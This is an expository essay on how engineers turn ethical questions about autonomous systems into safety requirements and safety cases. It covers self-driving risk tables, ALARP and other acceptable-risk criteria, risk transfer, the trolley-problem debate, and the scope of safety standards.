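# Turning ethical concerns into safety requirements for autonomous systems without choosing an ethical theory

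## What is a safety requirement, and how do ethical questions reach it?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions as it operates. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. Others diagnose patients, provide companionship to people who need care, or guard perimeters with weapons. Safety engineers study how a machine could hurt someone, try to make that less likely, and give regulators grounds to believe they have succeeded. With most machines, they could leave moral judgement to the driver, doctor or soldier at the controls. The designers of an autonomous system must decide in advance how it will act when protecting one person endangers another, but their training gives them no authority to decide whose danger counts for more. One response, which builds on ordinary safety work, is to write safety requirements that leave this moral question for someone else to answer,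 and then show that the machine conforms to the answer.

### One hazard, from estimate to safety case

A self-driving car has stopped at an intersection behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal. The car could see the signal by moving into the left lane, but its sensors may have missed a vehicle approaching from behind in that lane. A Google patent describes this situation, and the transport researcher Noah Goodall uses it in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) to explain how a machine can weigh risks.

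A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Here it is the car entering a lane that another vehicle is about to fill. Usually nothing would come of it. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Goodall's illustration is a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which gives an expected loss of one life. The patent applies the same sum to the lane change, with these figures among others:

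| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car spoils its own planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The hazard scores 3. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may not resemble those in any real car. Someone still had to decide that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle and 2,000 times as bad as a spoiled turn. Crash records can help estimate the probabilities, but they cannot determine those ratios.

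A *safety requirement* is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do to control a hazard. For example, an engineer might write that the car shall not begin a lane change unless its sensors have confirmed that the target lane is clear for 60 metres behind. A tester can check this by putting a vehicle 50 metres back in that lane and seeing whether the car begins to change lanes. "The car shall change lanes with due care" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify what the car must do.

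Evidence that the car meets the requirement comes from such trials, simulation, and analysis of how often the sensors fail. Mileage on public roads is weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Björn Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, cites a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that starts from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers therefore takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it is 20% better would take 11 billion miles, or some 500 years on their estimate (another researcher put it at 84). Catherine Menon, in *A White Paper Discussing Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, makes the more basic objection that a car must be safe before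 it goes on the road, so it has to be tested in a controlled setting, and engineers then have to show that the setting resembles a road.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case is an argument of the same form about any property. The top claim of a safety case might be that the car is acceptably safe in daytime traffic in one city. Claims about each hazard support it, and requirements and test results support those claims, so a sceptical reader can trace the top claim down to the evidence and find any weak step.

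In Britain, the test for "acceptably" is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer must keep reducing risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. Suppose a second rear-facing radar would prevent one death over the life of a fleet, and that preventing a death is worth $9.4 million, the US Department of Transportation's 2015 figure. If the radar cost $10 million, the developer could refuse to fit it under a plain cost-benefit test but not under ALARP, because $10 million is not grossly more than $9.4 million. If it cost $500 million, the developer could refuse under ALARP too. Deciding how much more counts as "grossly" more is itself partly an ethical judgement.

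Menon points out that ALARP deals only with safety and has no mechanism for accepting more risk in return for better security or capability. Several designs may also satisfy ALARP while exposing different people to risk. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, a position paper for a British working group of safety engineers, Menon and Alexander (2018) observe that nuclear standards discuss how to balance one risk against another, whereas much guidance elsewhere requires only that the total risk be ALARP. They want developers to state a priority among the risks, which they call a risk profile. Without one, someone still chooses among the designs that satisfy ALARP, but may do so without noticing.

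### Where a car drives in its lane

Menon and Alexander take their example of such a choice from the philosopher Patrick Lin. An autonomous car travelling between a truck and a small car drives a little nearer to the small car. A developer could defend this on the grounds that human drivers do the same, and that a collision with the small car would do less harm to the people inside the autonomous one. But it puts the safety of those people, and of the truck's occupants, ahead of the safety of the people in the small car. The reverse policy, keeping closer to heavy vehicles or to models with good crash protection, might make a collision less severe, but it would deliberately raise the risk for people who bought a safe car. Menon and Alexander hold that a developer must justify either policy, both ethically and in the safety case.

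Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, discusses the same pair of vehicles in an unavoidable crash and writes that software preferring to hit one kind of vehicle "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". Lane position is the milder and more common case.

The disputed behaviour also has an engineering history. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent granted to Google, describes a method in which the car's computer estimates how long it will be alongside each nearby object, looks up a sideways distance to keep from that type of object, gives each distance a weight, and computes a path from the weighted distances. Trucks get more room than small vehicles because trucks tend to wobble. Cyclists and pedestrians get more room because hitting them has worse consequences. The inventors present the distances as imitations of human driving,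 so a designer could arrive at this behaviour without intending to favour anyone.

Discussing a later patent by the same inventors, Goodall concludes that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. This is *risk transfer*, a change that lowers risk for some people and raises it for others, and nobody consented to it. Goodall thinks it seems unfair, even if legal, but that the public might accept it if developers explained how the software distributes risk and why.

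How much risk a car can shift between road users in ordinary driving is partly an empirical question. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that could minimise the risk to the car itself, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Switching from minimising the car's own risk to minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. The exact percentages may not hold on real roads, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements. The experiment does show that one term in a cost function can redistribute risk in everyday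 manoeuvres such as merging and turning left.

Medicine involves similar choices. Whoever sets the alarm threshold on a diagnostic device divides the harm between two groups of patients. A low threshold leads to needless and sometimes harmful treatment for healthy people, while a high one leaves sick people untreated.

### What three ethical theories would have the machine do

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Menon and Alexander describe three that recur when engineers discuss these choices.

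Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome. A consequentialist designer would estimate the total expected harm for each lane position and choose the position with the least, regardless of who bore it. Lin describes a harder case, in which a car on a cliff road meets a school bus. If each of the 30 people in the two vehicles has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision, the expected toll is ten deaths, so the car should drive off the cliff and kill its one occupant. This approach is similar to normal safety practice, and it always yields some action. Menon and Alexander object that it ignores who is responsible for a risk and who agreed to bear it. Goodall illustrates the problem with a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and always chooses the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive.

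Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to duties and rules. A machine designed on this view would follow instructions such as "do not injure any person", or in the lane example perhaps "give every vehicle the same clearance", without adding up results. Such rules are simpler to encode than a harm calculation, but somebody has to supply one for every situation the machine may meet. They can also lead to bad choices when outcomes are uncertain. Goodall considers a proposed system in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. To follow its rule about other vehicles, such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing one, even if braking would result in a slow and much milder collision.

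Virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. Menon and Alexander narrow this to altruism, so a virtuous car would sacrifice itself and its passenger to spare a third party, and by extension would drive nearer the truck and accept the worse crash. They remark that a military system built this way would be "of questionable utility". The narrowing loses most of what philosophers mean by virtue, but it is hard to see what else an engineer could write as a requirement. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) leaves character-based theories aside for much the same reason, because they do not sort individual actions into right and wrong.

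### The engineer's ethics and the machine's

Menon and Alexander separate engineering ethics from implemented ethics, because an honest, competent and careful engineer can still build a car that crowds small cars. *Engineering ethics* covers the professional duties of the people who build the system, including integrity, rigour, and respect for the law and the public interest. Bodies such as the Royal Academy of Engineering write these duties into codes. *Implemented ethics* covers the ethical choices in the system's own behaviour, such as whose safety it favours or when a weapon may fire. People broadly agree on engineering ethics but may not agree at all on implemented ethics, where what they accept differs between countries and between uses.

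Developers' professional ethics can still affect the system they build. Menon and Alexander argue that if developers ignored their professional code, any argument for the safety of their product is weak, because nobody can trust the test records. A code can also bear directly on the system's behaviour. Lin cites the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' pledge against age discrimination as a reason not to build a car that would hit a grandmother rather than a child. But such a code rules out only a few designs and doesn't settle routine details such as the car's position in its lane.

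Ethical decisions programmed into a system may also be judged more strictly than a human driver's. A driver startled by a small animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Lin notes that prosecution is unlikely, because the driver had a split second to react and no bad intent. A programmer whose code produced the same swerve had months to consider it. Lin also imagines a car waiting at a crossing while children pass in front of it. The car detects a truck about to hit it from behind and moves out of the way, so the truck hits the children. A driver might have done the same in panic. Lin writes that if the programmer foresaw this outcome, one could construe it as premeditated homicide, and if not, as gross negligence. These are a philosopher's labels rather than a court's, but the difference between driver and programmer is real enough. Menon says that the engineer "owns" the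 risk in a way that a driver may not. Similarly, a soldier under fire can plead stress for breaking the rules of engagement, but the designer of a sentry gun cannot.

One blog post on robot cars, *Yikes*, objects that such a high standard might be unfair and could delay the technology. The objection has some force for freak accidents, because no programmer could list them all. It is much weaker for lane position, because that choice recurs on every trip, its effects are foreseeable, and the same software repeats it in every car of the fleet. Menon and Alexander's version of the argument assumes that developers set the machine's responses before release, and it excludes systems that keep learning in use.

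### The trolley problem and the quarrel over it

For much of the 2010s, public discussion of machine ethics was about a more dramatic subject, the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a trolley whose brakes have failed. The driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another and kill one. Later writers replaced the trolley with a self-driving car. In Goodall's version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car can hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant.

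Goodall suspects that the media adopted the trolley problem because it was already well known and offered a stark choice with certain outcomes and an obvious moral. It was also easy to turn into a survey. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but were less keen to buy one and disapproved of regulations enforcing such behaviour. The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, gathered the public's preferences about whom a car should hit. The lawyer Bryant Walker Smith asked people to calm down about the trolley problem in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015). He recalled raising a variant of it himself in 2012 to argue that design does not always have a single right answer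 and that engineers should not presume to know it.

Engineers replied that they had not yet encountered such a case, and that if one arose, the car had probably made a mistake a few seconds earlier. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), found a tension in the scenario. A car moving slowly enough to choose whom it hits could usually avoid hitting anyone, and at speeds too high to avoid a crash, it probably lacks the control to choose.

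Lundgren's criticism goes further. He expects autonomous cars to crash, so his argument does not rely on the engineers' confidence. He argues that answers to crash dilemmas do not transfer to real decisions, because the dilemmas have certain outcomes while real decisions involve probabilities, which people weigh differently. A choice between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman also assumes that the car can recognise both of them instantly. A programmer cannot work out what to do in a three-vehicle collision in the rain from a majority preference for saving women over men, and a majority may also prefer something wicked.

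Lundgren cares more about priorities than method. Crash ethics concerns only accidents in which the car has a meaningful choice, and he thinks proper safety requirements could save many more people than crash ethics could. We must also first ask whether autonomous cars should be on the road at all, and he examines a plausible condition for allowing them, that they be at least as safe as human-driven cars. This condition leaves open what counts as "safe". Roundabouts produce more accidents than four-way crossings but fewer serious ones, so which is safer depends on whether we count accidents or deaths. It also leaves open which human-driven cars to use for comparison. In American figures that Lundgren cites, human error causes about 93% of accidents, and drink accounts for a third of those errors, speeding for 30% and distraction for 20%. Alcohol locks and speed controls could prevent many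 of these errors, so the fair comparison is with human-driven cars of the near future. In *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles*, Lundgren (2024) makes the same objection to a study that compared Waymo's driverless cars with old human-driven ones. Koopman and Widen would add further conditions to any overall comparison, including that developers limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups.

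*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Geoff Keeling, 2019) gives the best-developed defence of the dilemmas. Keeling argues that a case can be relevant even if it will never happen, just as the ideal gas law describes real gases across a wide range of conditions although no real gas is ideal. A dilemma leaves out distracting details so that we can see which features of an act matter morally. Suppose that a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an autonomous car could save the crowd by ramming and killing the rider. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling expects that most people would find this too much to require, so something besides the amount of harm must count, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

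Keeling answers the complaint about probabilities with the standard model of choice under risk, in which the car should select the act with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where each $\omega_i$ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or does not), $cr$ is the car's degree of belief in it, $x_i$ is what the act would lead to in that case, and $u$ is the moral value of that result. Trolley cases, he says, bear only on $u$. In the patent's table, that is the magnitude column, the one that crash records could not fill in. He gives up a good deal elsewhere: he agrees that nobody should feed dilemmas into a car as instructions for crashing, and wants them to inform the discussions in which engineers, philosophers and others settle a design.

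So Keeling is right that rarity is a poor reason for ignoring dilemmas. Lundgren replies that the formula leaves out what is distinctive about risk. He draws on Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, which others may override only under specific conditions. The driver of the small car will probably never collide with the autonomous one, but she can still object to being exposed to the risk and to having had no say in it. Keeling defines results broadly enough that $u$ could include this objection, but a trolley case cannot help us decide how much weight to give it, because every outcome in a trolley case is certain.

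## Where does safety end and ethics begin?

The driver of the small car can object to a risk that she never agreed to bear. Safety engineers have long had rules for deciding how much risk a machine may impose on people like her. Those rules contain moral judgements, which makes the border between safety and ethics hard to draw. Engineers cannot show that a risk is acceptable on technical grounds alone and leave the rest to philosophers, regulators or voters, and they disagree about how many more moral judgements belong in their work.

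### What makes a risk acceptable

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51, is a common guide for the committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". An engineer therefore has to know something about what society values to apply the definition of safety. ISO/IEC also mention other considerations that can determine the tolerable level of risk, including cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, but do not rank them.

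Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures in cars' electronic systems, a car is safe if it poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares this with UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles. Under UL 4600, "safe" means having an acceptable level of remaining risk as defined in the safety case, so whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means.

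The first two definitions refer the engineer to society and the third refers back to the developer, but none gives a number for acceptable risk. No single body can provide society's answer, so in practice a regulator or a company chooses the number. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), a consultancy's introduction to the subject, says that the numbers represent an organisation's own judgement of what risk is acceptable, and that technical advice can guide that judgement but not determine it.

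In Britain, the regulator of workplace risk is the Health and Safety Executive. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it sorted the available rules into three kinds:

- An equity-based criterion starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. It usually becomes a limit that no individual's risk may exceed.
- A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure, expressed in money, with its cost.
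- A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

A robot that carries drugs along hospital corridors might occasionally knock someone over. Under an equity-based rule, the hospital would ask whether any one person, such as a frail patient who walks the same corridor every day, faces too much risk. Under a utility-based rule, it would add up the injuries that a better sensor would prevent and buy the sensor if preventing them was worth more than the sensor cost. Under a technology-based rule, it would buy the best sensor on the market without comparing its cost with the benefit.

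Each rule has a weakness. The sum does not account for who gets hurt, the limit can force a hospital to spend heavily on a remote danger, and requiring the best technology can use money that would do more good elsewhere. The Executive therefore combined them. It suggested that a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefit. Below about 1 in a million, regulators would not usually ask for further precautions. Between those levels, the ALARP test applies.

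The risk limit for workers is ten times higher than the limit for the public. The usual justification is that workers know the dangers of their job, have some choice about taking it and are paid for it, while the public has the risk imposed on it. This argument rests on consent and fair exchange rather than accident statistics, so someone who rejected it could accept all the statistics and still want a different limit.

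### One system under three criteria

European railway engineers use two further criteria, both in the standard EN 50126. The French one, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new system to carry no more total risk than the equivalent existing one. Because the comparison is overall, the new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

The German criterion is minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, and counts only deaths connected with technology, work, sport and transport, leaving out disease and congenital conditions. The standard puts that rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. On the assumption that a person lives among about 20 technical systems, any one of them may add at most a twentieth of the rate:

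$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-4}}{20} = 10^{-5}$$

A new system may therefore expose an individual to a risk of death of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

Suppose an old transport system killed 10 people a year and its autonomous replacement kills 8. For another £1 million a year, the operator could prevent one of the 8 deaths. The replacement is at least as good as the old system, because it kills two fewer people a year. But it fails ALARP, because the improvement would cost less than its benefit. The British government's recent figures for transport put the value of preventing a death at more than £2 million. The replacement would also fail at the Executive's 2001 figure of about £1 million, because a cost equal to the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

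Someone must decide separately how far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit. As a starting point, British nuclear inspectors have used multipliers that the Executive offered to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the operator would have to spend up to £4 million to prevent one when the risk to the public is low, and up to £20 million when it is high.

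Now suppose the total is still 8, but the old system killed only passengers, while the new one kills 2 passengers and 6 of the 300,000 people who live along the route.

| Criterion | 8 deaths among 2 million passengers | 2 passengers and 6 of 300,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the old system | Passes (8 against 10) | Passes (8 against 10) |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Passes (0.4 in 100,000) | Fails (2 in 100,000 for residents) |
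| ALARP, before spending the £1 million | Fails | Fails |

The table is based on the assumption that everyone within a group faces the same risk. Moving most of the deaths from passengers to residents changes the verdict only under the criterion that limits each individual's risk. An operator that chose "at least as good" could truthfully report a safer system, even though fewer passengers would die only because more residents who never ride on it would. The choice of criterion determines whether transferring risk counts against a system, and the engineers may have made that choice years earlier for reasons unrelated to the residents.

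In *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) argue that engineers of safety-critical systems have a duty to identify and respond to ethical issues of this sort, and that the hardest dilemmas arise in decisions about acceptable risk. They add that an engineer's ethical responsibility does not necessarily have the same limits as the engineer's contract. In the railway example, a supplier might have a contract to reduce passenger deaths and no instructions about residents, but its engineers would still know where the train was going.

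### Leaving ethics outside

One response is to accept that somebody must make these judgements but keep them out of engineering guidance. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, did this in SCSC-153B, a set of safety objectives for autonomous systems in any industry. Its working group deliberately left out laws, regulations and explicit consideration of ethics, calling ethics important but out of scope.

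The appendices show where this border runs, because in them the working group compares its safety objectives with guidance from others. One comparison is with the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which a European Union expert group released in 2020. Developers use ALTAI to assess their own systems by answering questions about matters such as privacy, fairness and human control. The working group looked for a safety objective that dealt with each question.

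| Subject of the ALTAI question | Matching safety objective | The working group's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Users relying too much on the system | Keep the system safe despite faults and foreseeable misuse | Over-reliance is a form of misuse |
| Attachment, addiction and manipulation | Define acceptably safe behaviour | None |
| Damage to the environment | Define acceptably safe behaviour | Assumes that "safe" covers environmental harm |
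| The right to privacy | An objective about information security | More about security than privacy |
| Diversity of the people in the data | Data must capture the required behaviour; measure performance objectively | None |
| The definition of fairness | None | No directly associated objective |
| Effects on jobs and skills | None | A social effect unrelated to safety |
| An ethics review board | None | Ethics is out of scope |

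The safety objective in the first match covers only the part of ALTAI's concern that involves injury to patients. A doctor who stops checking a diagnostic system's results will miss its mistakes, and a safety engineer can treat this as misuse and design against it, perhaps by making the doctor record an opinion before seeing the system's. ALTAI's question, however, is about human autonomy. If the system never made a mistake, the safety problem would disappear, but the doctor would still have given up her own judgement.

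Whether environmental harm is a safety problem depends on how harm is defined. Guide 51 includes damage to property and the environment, while ISO 26262 limits harm to injury to people. An autonomous tanker that leaked oil without hurting anyone would therefore have a safety problem only under Guide 51's definition. The working group's assumption is reasonable, but the match holds only if a developer makes that assumption explicitly.

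The matches for attachment and manipulation are the most surprising. Suppose a companion robot encourages a lonely man to spend all day with it. The working group places this under an objective that requires the developer to define acceptably safe behaviour. The objective covers the robot's conduct only if the developer's definition does, and the match does not require the developer to treat loneliness as a safety matter. The document leaves out *explicit* consideration of ethics, but whoever writes the definition will consider ethics implicitly. The working group also places environmental damage and the question of whether the machine needs a stop button under this objective.

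For the concerns at the other end of the table, the group leaves the question to others. It treats a robot's effect on care workers' jobs as a consequence of deploying the robot, which better software or sensors would not address. This is defensible, although understaffing can also injure patients. The missing definition of fairness matters more, because the group's objectives help engineers find bias in the data. An engineer can use them to discover that a system works less well for some people, but no objective determines whether the difference is unfair.

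The Safety Critical Systems Club has since published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024). Its summary describes a scope much like that of SCSC-153B, with little about law and nothing about staff competence. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion of ethics. The comparisons, which state that exclusion, are now in a separate document, the club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024). The club removed the comparisons from later editions because it had gained confidence in the objectives, and it does not plan to update the comparisons. An engineer who reads only the newer guidance will therefore miss the most detailed account of what the objectives omit.

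Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) take the same narrow view in a more recent British document, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They set out a process for building a safety case, from describing where the system will operate to testing it, but give no guidance on ethics or law. The process takes acceptance criteria as an input from people who have already considered those subjects.

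Hawkins and colleagues recognise how difficult that input is to produce. They write that defining "sufficiently safe" involves people's perception of machine risk, trade-offs between new risks and benefits, and complex ethical issues. For their guidance, they assume that an acceptable definition exists. Their model safety case includes a place for it and a separate argument that the definition is acceptable. This is more useful than leaving the definition out of the model, because a reviewer can see when it is missing. But a developer who has no definition and is due to launch in three months will be tempted to write one without consulting anyone.

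### Bringing ethics inside

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, propose redefining safety instead. They start from the experience of driverless taxis on American streets. By August 2023, emergency services in San Francisco had reported 55 cases of the taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. In many of these cases the car had not hit anything. It had stopped to avoid a crash, sometimes in front of a fire engine, because it had met a situation it could not handle.

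The stopped car is behaving as its designers intended, so its behavior is hard to describe as a malfunction, which is what ISO 26262 addresses. No one proved that a delay had hurt a particular person, either. But someone can die because a fire crew arrives late, and an ordinary count of collisions would never connect that death with the car. Koopman and Widen conclude that a vehicle can avoid crashes while making everyone around it less safe.

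They also want safety to include patterns of risk. Of the 74 incidents, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of the city. An engineer who examines each incident separately will not notice this cluster. The cluster alone doesn't show that the companies treated residents unfairly, because the district is also among the busiest in the country for emergency calls, which gives robotaxis more emergencies to obstruct.

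In their starker, hypothetical example of risk transfer, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people used to die each year, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 now die, 40 of them pedestrians. That is 70 fewer deaths inside vehicles and 20 more on foot. Koopman and Widen say that some of those affected would find this outcome problematic even though total harm had fallen.

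A total can also conceal negligence. American regulators oversaw the recall of a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and made roads safer overall. They think people would still regard the car as unreasonably risky because its maker had automated a breach of traffic law. If the car then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the maker could face a claim for negligent driving, and citing fewer collisions elsewhere would be a poor answer to the injured person.

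Koopman and Widen therefore propose that engineers treat safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of reducing a quantity. They define a *safety constraint* as a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. Sufficiently low total risk would usually be one constraint. Others might limit the risk to pedestrians, forbid rolling stops, or require the car to leave the lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the car calculates that a collision is unlikely. Koopman and Widen also extend *loss* to include damage to property, the environment and society, and *risk* to include patterns of loss. A system is acceptably safe if its safety case shows that it meets all the constraints.

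The proposal makes some ethical demands easy to test. A tester can check whether a stopped taxi gets out of the way of a fire engine, even though no engineer can calculate every way the taxi might affect a city. The proposal also suits engineers who do not want to choose between ethical theories, since they can set both a limit on pedestrian deaths and a limit on total deaths.

However, the definition lets stakeholders turn "other aspects" of a system into safety constraints without providing a test for which requirements qualify. Taxi drivers have a stake in driverless taxis, and the loss of their livelihoods is arguably a harm to society. If they required the operator to protect their jobs, would a fleet that replaced them be unsafe? The working group that wrote SCSC-153B had a clear answer. Koopman and Widen would have the safety case specify to whom the safety must be acceptable. This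 at least forces its authors to list the stakeholders, but they would still have to justify the list.

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that a constraint can also reduce a system's total benefit, and possibly even its total safety. In the pedestrian example, a government that rejected the automated cars would prevent 20 pedestrian deaths a year but forgo saving 70 people in vehicles. There may be good reasons to do that, particularly if the pedestrians gain nothing from the cars. But "unsafe" is a confusing label for a system that halves the number of deaths, and a regulator who used it might never have to tell the families of the 70 that their relatives had died for the sake of a fairer distribution of harm.

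*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the argument while keeping the ordinary meaning of "safety". BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and shows the trade-offs between them. It is integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the case, and grounded because it keeps established safety practices such as attention to context. Under this approach, the automated cars could be safer overall but still unacceptable because of their effect on pedestrians.

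The BIG argument and SACE share several authors at the University of York, including Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid. These researchers can hold both positions consistently if SACE's narrow process supplies the technical part of the BIG argument's wider case. An engineer following SACE would need criteria for acceptable risk, and the people responsible for the wider argument would have to set those criteria, taking privacy and equity into account. It would be inconsistent to follow SACE and then present its conclusion as an answer to the wider question.

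### The argument over scope

Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has grown in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words about harm come to cover more things over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, but now also covers unintentional acts and conduct between adults at work.

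Fearnley and Habli find the same two shifts in discussions of AI. Safety has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, the erosion of democracy and human extinction, and also milder harms. Safety engineers traditionally worried about death, injury and severe psychological damage, while researchers now include a chatbot's effect on someone's mood. They don't judge whether the expansion is progress overall, but they describe its benefits and drawbacks.

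Treating ethical concerns as part of safety can make safety work lose focus. After governments met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that their declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency for workplace safety to prevent discrimination and save people's jobs as well. The United States has other agencies that deal with discrimination, so the comparison supports dividing the work more than it supports ignoring discrimination. It is less reassuring for autonomous systems, because there may be no other agency to handle the concerns left out of safety.

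Defining safety narrowly also makes it harder to hide a bad safety record. If "safe" covers privacy, fairness and protection from physical injury, a company can improve one and advertise a safer product while another gets worse. Fearnley and Habli describe a related problem, "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as advances in safety. They warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the concept may be too broad to use.

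The best reason for a narrow scope, to my reader's eye and an assessor's alike, is that engineers can defend it.

Engineers know how to estimate the chance that a sensor will fail, but they have no comparable expertise in how much privacy a patient should give up. An assessor can check claims about the chance of failure against evidence and ask engineers not to go beyond such claims.

Supporters of a wider scope can reply that the narrow one has always involved ethics. The 1 in 10,000 limit, the value of a prevented death and the choice to compare totals are all moral judgements, and engineers apply them daily. Koopman and Widen want the standards to state the wider meaning explicitly, rather than keep the old definitions and encourage engineers to read them generously. The phrase "societal moral concepts" might cover almost anything, but a company that only wants to comply has an incentive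 to choose the cheapest reading.

A wider scope can also make a safety case clearer. Fearnley and Habli argue that once "safety" no longer has an agreed meaning, developers have to specify which harms they considered, whom they protected and how they made the trade-offs. Porter, Habli and McDermid (2024) have already proposed extending assurance cases to ethical principles, in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. But a wider scope helps only if developers are specific, and writing "we considered all relevant harms" doesn't make a safety case any clearer.

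### Three difficult cases

A hospital's infusion pump feeds drugs into a patient's vein and adjusts the dose automatically. A nurse must enter a password to override it, which keeps intruders out but delays the nurse in an emergency. If an intruder would try to change the dose, both the intrusion and the delay endanger the patient, and an engineer with a narrow scope can compare the two risks in the usual way. SCSC-153B covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and Guide 51 warns committees against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one.

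If the password only protects the patient's records, the delay is still a physical risk, but the benefit is confidentiality, which, as Menon pointed out, ALARP cannot weigh against safety. An engineer who considered only safety would remove the password. With a wider scope, the engineer could treat confidentiality as a constraint and look for a pump that was both safe and confidential. One option is an emergency button that lets any nurse change the dose without a password, while the records stay locked. The wider scope helps here mainly because the engineer considers both demands together while the design can still change.

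Event logging is harder, because better design may not remove the conflict between safety and privacy. If a care robot drops an elderly woman while lifting her out of bed, investigators will want to know what its cameras recorded and why it moved as it did. SCSC-153B requires developers to support such investigations. In its example of how strictness could vary, the least critical systems need to record only their most recent computation, while the most critical should keep records for a longer, operationally relevant period. A more dangerous robot would therefore record more of what happens in the woman's bedroom.

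The safety objectives give no strong reason against filming the woman. As the ALTAI comparison shows, the objective closest to privacy concerns security, so encrypting the video would satisfy it. Encryption would stop a thief from watching her undress, but it would not address her objection to being filmed at all. ALARP offers little help either. The test descends from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the judge weighed risk against a sacrifice of "money, time or trouble", and her loss of privacy is none of these in the ordinary sense.

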